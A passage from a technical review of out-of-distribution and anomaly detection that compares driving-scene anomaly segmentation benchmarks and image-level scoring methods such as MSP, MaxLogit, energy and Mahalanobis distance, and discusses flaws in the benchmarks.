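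A random score has an AUPR equal to the share of anomalous pixels, so an AUPR of 5.4% is still more than six times what guessing would give. The autoencoder's 0.7% on BDD-Anomaly is no better than guessing by this measure. Autoencoders work well on brain scans and factory products, but Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that street scenes are too complex for them.

The published figures may also overstate the performance of all the methods. To save memory, Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure on one image at a time and averaged the results. FPR95 therefore uses a different threshold for each image, whereas a car would have to use one threshold for all images.

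Later tests mostly support MaxLogit. Galesso and colleagues trained two other segmentation networks on the CAOS data, and MaxLogit had a higher AUPR than MSP for both networks on both datasets. On StreetHazards, however, its FPR95 was slightly worse with one network (23.3% against 22.4%) and clearly worse with the other (27.7% against 22.0%). Basart tested another method, which compares the network's probabilities with those typical of each class, and found that it improved detection in every task except segmentation, perhaps because a single pixel means less than a whole image.

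### Are bicycles anomalies?

BDD-Anomaly treats motorcycles, bicycles and trains as anomalies, although all three are familiar on or near roads. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) refused to run their tests on it because most segmentation networks have already been trained on these objects. Their usual training set is Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from European cities that labels all three classes.

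This objection does not apply to the original experiment, because the network trained only on BDD100K images without the three classes and had no label for bicycles. But the benchmark can't test a network that has already learned about bicycles from other data, which limits its use for comparing large pretrained models.

Bogdoll and colleagues make the broader point that these held-out classes are not rare in the real world. A method could do well on bicycles and still fail on the lost cargo that a car needs to detect. The range of anomalies is also narrow. BDD100K as a whole contains 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and only 180 trains, so bicycles probably make up most of the test anomalies. Trains also look a lot like buses, which are a known class. Another dataset, Vistas-NP, avoids such similarities by holding out every class of human, but people are not unusual on a street either.

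Some labels are also wrong. Chan and colleagues found images in which annotators had marked known objects as trains or bicycles, and considered this a serious obstacle to fair evaluation. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the data by hand, estimated that label errors affected 3.9% of images, and judged the effect small. Researchers have since adapted the dataset. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) also reports results on a version that treats bicycles as a known class, leaving only trains and motorcycles as anomalies.

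### Real obstacles and pasted ones

Other benchmarks test whether a detector can find objects that do not belong on a road. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues built the oldest, *Lost and Found* (2016), at the car maker Daimler. They cite about 25,000 crashes a year caused by road debris in the United States. They placed objects such as pallets and balls on real streets and filmed them from a car with two cameras, producing 2,104 labelled frames. Of the 35 kinds of object in the test frames, 26 also appear in the training frames, so only nine are new to a network trained on those frames. Many frames are nearly identical because they come from the same videos. The dataset also labels children and bicycles as hazards, although both appear in the Cityscapes training data.

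In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) removed those cases and labelled the rest of each scene. They also built larger test sets by pasting objects into Cityscapes images. One set uses cut-outs of animals, furniture and other things from PASCAL VOC photographs. Another uses web images, which they planned to replace every three months so that nobody could tune a method to them. They kept most of the test data secret for the same reason.

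The table gives average precision, an estimate of AUPR, for some of their results. "Feature density" fits a flow model to the segmentation network's internal features instead of the pixels. The "void" method adds a class and trains it on the parts of Cityscapes images that fit none of the usual classes. The Dirichlet method trains the network to produce a distribution over possible class probabilities, which should be flat for unfamiliar pixels.

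| Method | Pasted, PASCAL VOC | Pasted, web (March 2019) | Pasted, web (June 2019) | Real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| MSP | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Feature density | 62.1% | 78.9% | 41.9% | 4.3% |
| Void class | 45.0% | 52.9% | 56.8% | 10.3% |
| Dirichlet | 31.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 34.3% |

The feature density method did best on the March images but lost almost half its score by June. By then, Blum and colleagues had improved how they blended objects into the scene, adding motion blur, depth blur and glow effects. This suggests that the method had partly been detecting the pasting. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this weakness in Fishyscapes and built StreetHazards to avoid it. The drop on real obstacles is also due to the objects being much smaller and the streets looking different from those in Cityscapes.

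The results also depend heavily on the segmentation network. On the real obstacles, Hendrycks and colleagues report that replacing MSP with MaxLogit raised AUPR from 6.0% to 38.1%. Galesso and colleagues measured a rise from 3.1% to 10.3% with a different network.

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) tests a method described below on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 real photographs from the web. SegmentMeIfYouCan extends this set to RoadAnomaly21, which has 100 photographs and 26 kinds of anomaly, including elephants and pianos. Anomalies fill about 14% of the pixels, so small size is much less of a problem here. They can also appear anywhere, even in the sky.

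The second SegmentMeIfYouCan dataset, RoadObstacle21, has 327 photographs of obstacles on the road. Chan and colleagues placed 31 kinds of object on different road surfaces, including gravel and snow-lined asphalt. These obstacles fill 0.12% of the pixels. The benchmark scores only the road area, which focuses the test on real hazards but takes the road's location as given. Chan and colleagues keep the labels of both test sets secret and publish a ranking of submitted methods.

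Both datasets are small, and most of their photographs show clear daytime scenes. Chan and colleagues also collected 85 images taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because the images differed too much from the training data. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the earlier benchmarks for this lack of variety and introduces ComsAmy, a test set with varied weather, more complex driving scenes and a broader mix of anomalies.

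### Counting objects instead of pixels

SegmentMeIfYouCan also measures how many objects a method finds. The calculation starts from a real anomaly $G$, a connected group of pixels, and joins all the predicted regions that touch it into one region $P$. It then computes

$$\text{adjusted overlap}=\frac{|G\cap P|}{|G\cup P|-|P\cap O|}$$

where $O$ contains the pixels of all other real anomalies and the vertical bars count pixels. Without the subtraction, this would be the ordinary overlap between prediction and object, known as intersection over union.

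Suppose an object has 100 pixels, and a predicted region of 150 pixels covers 80 of them, 50 pixels of a second object next to it and 20 pixels of bare road. The ordinary overlap is 80/170, or 47%. The adjusted version leaves out the 50 pixels on the second object, because marking them was correct, and gives 80/120, or 67%. A car has to avoid both objects, so it matters little whether the detector marks them as one obstacle or two.

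An object counts as found if its overlap exceeds a threshold, and a predicted region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on real anomalies. The F1 score combines the two kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FN}+\text{FP}}$$

TP is the number of objects found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false regions. In the earlier example with ten objects, a detector that finds one and marks no false regions has an F1 of 18%. Chan and colleagues average this score over thresholds from 25% to 75%.

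The table gives their 2021 results, which do not include MaxLogit. Guessing would give an AUPR of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 AUPR | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadAnomaly21 F1 | RoadObstacle21 AUPR | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.0% | 72.0% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| ODIN | 33.1% | 71.7% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 15.4% | 10.0% |
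| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0% | 87.0% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| Void class | 36.8% | 63.5% | 7.6% | 9.2% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 25.9% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Road inpainting | not tested | not tested | not tested | 52.6% | 47.1% | 40.2% |
| SynBoost | 56.4% | 61.9% | 11.5% | 70.3% | 3.1% | 40.4% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 34.5% | 85.1% | 0.8% | 54.2% |

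The methods borrowed from image classification did poorly. Maximised entropy came close to solving the obstacle test on the pixel measures alone, with an AUPR of 85.1% and false alarms on 0.8% of normal pixels. But even at the most lenient threshold, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles (35%) and marked 151 false regions. Across the methods, many of the smallest obstacles had no marked pixels at all.

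The object scores rely on some knowledge of the test data. Chan and colleagues set each method's pixel threshold to the value that works best on the test labels. They also delete predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21, limits based on the sizes of the smallest real anomalies. Without this deletion, the F1 of maximised entropy on RoadObstacle21 falls from 54.2% to 30.3%.

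A method's rank also depends on the measure used. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* reports that its method, ContMAV, ranked first for FPR95 and average F1 in the public SegmentMeIfYouCan table, but fourth for AUPR and sixth for overlap.

### Outlier exposure for pixels

Maximised entropy is outlier exposure applied to segmentation. It takes a network already trained on Cityscapes and briefly retrains it with the penalty that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used for whole images in 2018, now applied to individual pixels. The outliers are photographs from COCO that contain none of the Cityscapes classes. The anomaly score is the entropy of the probabilities at each pixel,

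$$s_u = -\sum_c p_{u,c}\ln p_{u,c}$$

where $p_{u,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ at pixel $u$. The score is zero when the network is certain of one class and reaches ln 19, or about 2.94, when it spreads its probability evenly over the 19 classes of Cityscapes.

The retraining only slightly reduced accuracy on the known classes. The network's mean overlap with the correct labels on Cityscapes fell from 90.3% to 89.3%. The extra outliers also help other detectors. When Galesso and colleagues added this training to their own method, its AUPR on RoadAnomaly rose from 43.6% to 53.2%, and its FPR95 fell from 32.1% to 24.4%.

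As with image classifiers, the results depend heavily on which outliers are used in training. Blum and colleagues had tried the same idea using the void areas of Cityscapes as outliers. On the real obstacles in Fishyscapes, the retrained network had an average precision of 1.7%, compared with 2.9% when the original network's entropy was used as the anomaly score. Void areas are ordinary parts of a street that fit no class, so training on them probably does little to help a network detect foreign objects. Training an extra void class gave a higher average precision, 10.3%, but lowered the mean overlap on known classes from 80.3% to 70.4%.

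COCO photographs are much more varied, but the method treats every pixel in them as an outlier, so the network is never trained to find a small foreign object within a normal street. This may partly explain why it misses so many small obstacles.

### Redrawing the scene

Lis and colleagues look for unknown objects by checking whether the predicted labels can explain the image. Their method, image resynthesis, has three steps:

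1. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and usually gives wrong labels to an unknown object.
2. A second network draws a new street scene using only these labels.
3. A third network compares the new image with the original and marks the important differences.

For example, if the first network labels a moose as road and bushes, the second draws road and bushes, and the moose disappears. The third network has to learn which differences between the original and redrawn images matter, because simple subtraction could also flag a known object, such as a car, that may have a different colour when redrawn from its label.

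An ordinary autoencoder works from the image itself, so it may reproduce an unknown object too accurately for a comparison with the original to reveal it. Resynthesis avoids this because only the labels pass from the first network to the second. It reached an AUPR of 52.3% on RoadAnomaly21, nearly twice that of MSP. On the real obstacles in Fishyscapes, its AUPR was 5.1%, slightly below MSP's 5.6%.

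SynBoost gives the comparison network two more inputs, the entropy at each pixel and the gap in probability between the two most likely classes. This raised AUPR on RoadObstacle21 from 37.2% to 70.3%, although SynBoost also trains on outlier data. Road inpainting erases one patch of road at a time and fills it in from the surroundings. An obstacle in the patch disappears from the new image, and the comparison network marks the difference.

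### Checking context and scoring whole regions

Galesso and colleagues use the conflict between context and local appearance. Many segmentation networks contain several parallel parts that process areas of different sizes around each pixel. Their method, MOoSe, adds a small classifier to each part and averages the logits before taking the maximum. The classifiers' predictions tend to differ more for an oversized telephone in the road than for a car, so the telephone's largest averaged logit is lower.

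With MaxLogit, this raised AUPR from 13.6% to 15.2% on StreetHazards and from 10.7% to 12.5% on BDD-Anomaly. Averaging five separately trained networks was slightly less accurate and took almost five times as long. But MOoSe raises false alarms on small familiar objects such as street signs, because its classifiers disagree about those too.

Mask transformers, a newer type of network, propose a set of regions and give each region a single class instead of classifying pixels one by one. This reduces the uncertainty at boundaries. If no region covers part of the image with high confidence, that part may contain something unknown. *LARAD* (2026), which uses spatial reasoning to find road anomalies, cites several detectors based on such networks.

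Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, combine a mask transformer with two checks. They first draw a polygon around the road and look for gaps in it, since an object on the road leaves a hole in the region labelled "road". They then use CLIP to compare each candidate with descriptions of known classes, which removes false alarms caused by familiar objects. An operator can also add general descriptions of unknown objects. The method needs no retraining or outliers, and they report consistently strong results on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and RoadAnomaly. The overlap objection to CLIP's results probably applies here too.

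### From benchmarks to vehicles

At least one car maker, Daimler, has worked on the problem, through its involvement in Lost and Found. Its researchers' method uses the slight difference between the views of two cameras to estimate the slope of each small patch of the scene, then tests whether the patch fits flat road or an upright surface better. It does not rely on learned classes. It detected obstacles as low as 5 cm from 20 metres away, with few false alarms, and processed up to 20 images per second. The published tests use recorded video and do not describe a production car. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) later combined this kind of geometry with a neural network.

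Many of the learned methods were too slow for driving when Chan and colleagues timed them on a single graphics card. Maximised entropy took 1.07 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres. ODIN took 17 seconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 64. Faster hardware and smaller networks would reduce these times.

Changes in the road surface are harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues found that cracks and leaves can trigger false alarms, and that a network may mistake a whole gravel or wet road for an anomaly. These are covariate shifts, which a driving system should ignore. Chan and colleagues also warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for the road, because its images do not come close to covering every kind of anomaly. The benchmarks also score only the anomaly map, not whether a car would brake or steer in time.

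A pixel map does not show how far away an object is, and cameras can fail to capture small obstacles in poor light. On one dataset of deliberately dark and blurry pictures, the best camera-only method missed 1,100 of 1,203 obstacles. LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, could help with both problems, but in 2023 Bogdoll and colleagues found no public driving dataset that labelled anomalies in three dimensions. *ReinSeg* (2026), which presents a method for finding road anomalies in 3-D, cites one from 2025, Spotting the Unexpected.

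## Have later scoring methods beaten the early baselines?

Since 2016, researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to MSP for scoring whole images. Most leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a new anomaly score from its logits or final features. The papers that introduced these scores usually reported large gains over MSP. In side-by-side tests on cleaner data, the gains were much smaller, and some disappeared.

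### ODIN and energy

ODIN, introduced earlier, divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, so its score is

$$S(x;T)=\max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It computes this score after nudging the pixels by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ln S(x;T)\big)$$

In one test, Liang and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0012$, and the share of cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures that a CIFAR-10 classifier failed to flag as out-of-distribution fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

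A temperature that high nearly undoes the softmax. With $k$ classes and a large $T$,

$$S(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{k}\left(1+\frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. Ranking images by this score is almost the same as ranking them by how far the largest logit exceeds the average. Salehi and colleagues describe the effect as a return from softmax scores to the logits. ODIN therefore came close to MaxLogit two years before the *Scaling* paper.

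The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x)=-T\ln\sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

and normally set $T$ to 1. Higher energy means a less familiar input. The earlier formula linking MSP and MaxLogit then becomes

$$\ln \text{MSP}(x)=\max_i z_i+E(x)$$

A familiar image tends to have a high largest logit and a low energy. The log of the MSP score is the sum of these two terms, so they partly cancel and MSP loses information. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

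Energy is usually close to MaxLogit. Negative energy is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\ln k$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. The difference is greatest when many classes have similar logits.

The table shows how the scores can disagree about three images given to a four-class classifier. In every column, a higher number means a more familiar image.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Negative energy | Largest minus average logit |
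|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 0 | 0.33 | 6 | 7.10 | 1.50 |
| B | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.98 | 5 | 5.02 | 3.75 |
| C | 7, 4, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 7 | 7.05 | 4.25 |

MSP scores B as the most familiar, MaxLogit scores C highest and energy scores A highest. They differ most on image A, which fits three classes equally well. Energy combines the support for all three classes, MaxLogit includes the support for only one, and MSP gives a lower score because the three classes compete. Energy gives the better score if A shows a dog of uncertain breed, while MSP does if A shows an unknown animal that shares features with three known ones.

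Liu and colleagues argue that energy has a firmer theoretical basis than MSP because it corresponds to the probability density of the input. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this correspondence because, as noted for MaxLogit, its loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits.

The same paper turns energy into a rival to outlier exposure. Its penalty applies when a normal image has energy above one limit, $m_{\text{in}}$, or a training outlier has energy below another, $m_{\text{out}}$:

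$$\max\big(0,E(x_{\text{in}})-m_{\text{in}}\big)^2+\max\big(0,m_{\text{out}}-E(x_{\text{out}})\big)^2$$

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with this penalty reduced the average share of missed outliers to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

### Distances, clipped features and a virtual class

Other scores use the features from which the classifier computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, the same group that introduced the confidence loss, measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

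$$\min_c\ (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the distance used earlier for factory defects, with a separate average $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. It assumes that the classes form bell-shaped clusters that differ only in their centers. The full method also slightly changes the input pixels, as ODIN does, and combines the distances from several layers of the network.

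With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the outliers, the plain distance score had an AUROC of 93.9%, above MSP's 89.9% but below ODIN's 96.7%. Slightly changing the input pixels and combining scores from different layers raised the distance score's AUROC to 99.1%.

A later variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single cluster fitted to all the training data. This gives less weight to features that are unusual for every class, much as the likelihood ratio cancels the effect of an image's background.

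The nearest-neighbour score does not assume any cluster shape. It scales each feature vector to length one and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

$$\lVert \hat f(x)-\hat f(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

The detector has to store the training features and search them each time it scores a new image. Zhang and colleagues warn that stored features may also expose private training data.

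ReAct limits how much any one feature can contribute. It replaces each feature $h_j$ with

$$\bar h_j=\min(h_j,c)$$

then recomputes the logits and usually applies the energy score. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. A familiar image with features of 2, 2 and 2 has a logit of 6, while an outlier with features of 1, 1 and 9 has a logit of 11. Clipping at 2 lowers the outlier's logit to 4 and leaves the familiar image's at 6. ASH, a related method, removes most of the feature values and simplifies the rest.

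ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, then measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. Multiplying the length of this remainder, $r(x)$, by a constant $\alpha$ gives the logit of an imaginary extra class. The anomaly score is that class's softmax probability:

$$\frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}+\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

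This ranks images in the same order as $\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert+E(x)$, so ViM is in effect the energy score plus a penalty for features outside the usual directions.

### Why the early gains looked so large

Many early methods had settings that their inventors tuned on the test outliers. Lee and colleagues trained their combination of layers on 1,000 images from each pair of normal and outlier datasets. They also reported results with settings chosen without outliers, using only normal images and adversarially altered copies of them. The table gives AUROC for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on house numbers.

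| Score | Tuned on house numbers | Tuned without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (no tuning needed) | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ODIN | 93.9% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 84.4% |

Without access to the outliers, ODIN fell below the baseline and the Mahalanobis distance lost about three-quarters of its lead. This was one of the largest drops in the paper. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance lost less than four points on every test and always stayed ahead of ODIN and the baseline.

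Artefacts in the outlier images could also make them easier to detect. Liang and colleagues made two of their test sets by shrinking pictures from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, to 32 × 32 pixels. These resized sets became standard, but Tack and colleagues later found artefacts in them. A detector that responds to fine image detail can do well on these sets without recognising that the objects are unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues found that features from a network's early layers often worked better than those from its final layers on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which is consistent with the artefacts helping detection.

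Energy's original results also depended on the outlier set and the measure. Across six outlier sets, including the resized LSUN, the energy score cut the average share of outliers that a CIFAR-10 classifier missed from 51.0% to 33.0%. But average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers.

Papers were hard to compare because they used different test sets. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern.

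### Known objects in the "unknown" images

Moving to ImageNet avoided the tiny pictures, but it is difficult to find photographs that contain none of its 1,000 classes. *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets. The table gives the share found to contain an object from an ImageNet class.

| Outlier set | Images with a known object |
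|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors came from the labels. "Hayfield" counted as an unknown scene although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and most of the fungi in Species are mushrooms, which are also an ImageNet class. Other errors came from the contents of individual pictures, such as a zebra in a set of striped textures.

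These errors penalise better classifiers. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently identified the oranges in the background, and the benchmark counted this as a missed outlier. A weaker network mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector flagged the image, which the benchmark counted as correct. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector failed to flag contained known objects. ImageNet-21K includes the same 1,000 classes, so this contamination probably also lowered the Species scores in the *Scaling* paper.

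The audit uses a strict definition in which a picture is in-distribution if it contains any known object. An operator who cares about the main subject might still want an alarm for the flying fox.

Of eleven detection methods tested on NINCO with a range of classifiers, only relative Mahalanobis distance and scores based on the angle between feature vectors improved on MSP fairly consistently. Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained vision transformer gave the best single result, but with other networks it was often worse than MSP.

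Feature-based scores gained most from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. A check found no clear sign that this was because pretraining had covered some of the unknown classes. This weakens the objection that such overlap explains the success of pretrained detectors, at least for this test.

The paper also includes 17 simple synthetic tests, such as plain black or white images, which a camera fault could produce. ViM and both Mahalanobis scores failed several of them on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one modern network trained only on ImageNet, ViM and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image as normal, while MSP rejected them all. But MSP missed 60.5% of the images in another synthetic test on the same network.

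### The two OpenOOD comparisons

OpenOOD was the first large attempt to run the competing methods under the same conditions. In the 2022 version, Yang and colleagues compared 35 methods on nine benchmarks, using the same type of network for every method on a given dataset. They ran each method once, while the 2023 version averages three training runs per method, except on the full ImageNet.

Both teams included someone who had helped develop the methods being tested. Yixuan Li co-wrote both versions as well as the ODIN and energy papers, and Hendrycks co-wrote the first version. But the results do not obviously favour their methods. In the first version, outlier exposure had near- and far-OOD AUROCs of only 76.4% and 75.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.9% and 89.6% for MSP.

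That result is probably due more to the outliers than to the method. Yang and colleagues used all of Tiny ImageNet's training pictures, some of which show CIFAR classes, so training pushed the network to be uncertain about objects it was supposed to classify. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary classifier. The second version removed the overlapping classes. Accuracy was then 76.8%, and outlier exposure moved to the top of the near-OOD rankings.

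The table gives AUROC from the second version. The last column shows the best of the methods that train without real outliers. One of these methods, LogitNorm, removes differences in the overall size of the logits during training.

| Training data and test | MSP | MaxLogit | Outlier exposure | Best without real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0% | 87.5% | 94.8% | 92.7% (rotation prediction) |
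| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7% | 91.1% | 96.0% | 96.7% (LogitNorm) |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3% | 81.1% | 88.3% | 81.1% (MaxLogit) |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 88.4% (rotation prediction) |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.3% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 83.7% (MSP with tuned temperature) |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% | 94.5% (NPOS) |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 76.0% | 76.5% | not tested | 78.2% (ASH) |
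| ImageNet, far-OOD | 85.2% | 89.6% | not tested | 95.7% (ASH) |

Most of the progress since 2016 has been on far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet, ASH beats MSP by 10.5 points on far-OOD data but only 2.1 points on near-OOD data. No method in the table that trains without real outliers beats MSP by even one point on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200.

No method is best everywhere. ASH leads on ImageNet but scores only 75.3% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, almost 13 points below MSP. ASH and ReAct also do much worse when the ImageNet classifier is a vision transformer, whereas relative Mahalanobis distance does better. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which had looked nearly perfect in 2018, scores 58.7% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100.

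Rankings also depend heavily on the outlier sets. The 2022 comparison used Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O as the near-OOD sets for ImageNet. On these, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 80.8% and MSP had 69.3%. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with NINCO and SSB-hard. With the same type of network, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 71.1% and MSP rose to 76.0%.

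The newer test is also flawed, because 41.6% of the sampled SSB-hard images contained a known object. If those images scored like ordinary ImageNet photographs, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard (0.584 × 100 + 0.416 × 50). The true limit may be higher, since detectors often miss objects in the background, but some of the apparent lack of progress on near-OOD data may come from flaws in the test.

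Training the classifier better can improve detection as much as a new score can. AugMix, a training method designed to make classifiers more robust, mixes altered copies of each training image. On ImageNet, it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2% and MSP's from 76.0% to 77.5%.

Computing time can also affect the choice of method. MSP, MaxLogit and ReAct add almost no time to running a classifier. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH, the nearest-neighbour score and rotation prediction could take far longer.

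### New classes or a new appearance?

A detector can do well on an outlier set because the objects are new or because the pictures look different. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate these two causes by taking their outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose pictures were collected the same way as ImageNet's. They removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, as well as classes that people cannot reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins. They also removed all living things, because the labels for animals and plants overlap in inconsistent ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six hours checking the images.

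They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns below give the average AUROC for detecting new classes in OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from another source, and in ImageNet-OOD. The last column is for failure detection, in which the detector must also flag ordinary ImageNet pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Max-Cosine uses only the angle between the features and the class weights.

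| Score | OpenImage-O, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, new classes | ImageNet-OOD, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

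ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD. Max-Cosine has the largest lead over MSP on ImageNet-OOD, at 0.9 points. Much of the newer scores' advantage on other test sets may therefore come from how the images look.

In one example, a classifier was almost 100% confident about a photograph of an ostrich, and every score tested ranked the picture as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. MSP ranked the zoomed picture as more familiar than 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but the figure dropped to 83.7% for energy and about 61% for ViM and ReAct.

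They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a sound detector should do no better or worse than guessing. But several detectors rated blurred ImageNet pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Their scores on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they added drawings, corrupted images and other altered pictures of known objects to the normal ImageNet data. MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than ten points. MSP is therefore also sensitive to appearance, though *ImageNet-OOD* found it less sensitive than competing methods.

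MaxLogit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes but trails it by 2.8 points on failure detection. Yang and colleagues traced this to ordinary ImageNet images that the classifier mislabels. The two methods rank objects from new classes almost identically, but MaxLogit gives the mislabeled images higher familiarity scores than MSP does. This helps when only new classes count as outliers and hurts when the detector should catch mistakes.

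The study is limited as a general ranking because it leaves out animals and plants, uses no vision transformers or large pretrained networks, and takes each method's settings from its original paper. ReAct's poor average may partly reflect settings that do not suit all 13 networks.

### Which early claims have survived

More recent work has not produced a consistent winner. In 2026, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* found that energy outperformed MSP on plant-disease images without any retraining. In tests from the same year, Wan and colleagues again found large gains from outlier exposure on CIFAR but almost none on ImageNet-200. Newer papers have begun to use cleaner data, and the datasets in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) include NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

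Hendrycks and Gimpel's advice to compare every new detector with MSP has held up well. Several later scores beat MSP by a wide margin on far-OOD images, but the gains on near-OOD images are small. MSP is also still the best score in *ImageNet-OOD* for detecting a classifier's mistakes.

The evidence also still favors MaxLogit at scale, though less strongly. On the full ImageNet, MaxLogit beats MSP by 4.3 points on far-OOD data, but by less than one point on near-OOD data and on ImageNet-OOD. It performs about as well as the energy score and takes as little compute, so an operator has little reason to prefer either without testing both on the network in use.

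Outlier exposure still ranks first on near-OOD data for both CIFAR sets, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.3 on CIFAR-100, although some of the test outliers resemble the training ones. On ImageNet-200, it leads by only about one point on near-OOD data and does worse than MSP on far-OOD data. So there is good evidence for small images, but little for larger, more varied images, to support the 2018 claim that training on one collection of outliers helps detect very different ones.

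## Do these detectors answer the right question?

Most of the scores compared so far come from a classifier trained to tell known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such a classifier has no reason to learn what separates its classes from everything else, so no adjustment to the score can fix the resulting errors. The extended version of their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also critiques generative models.

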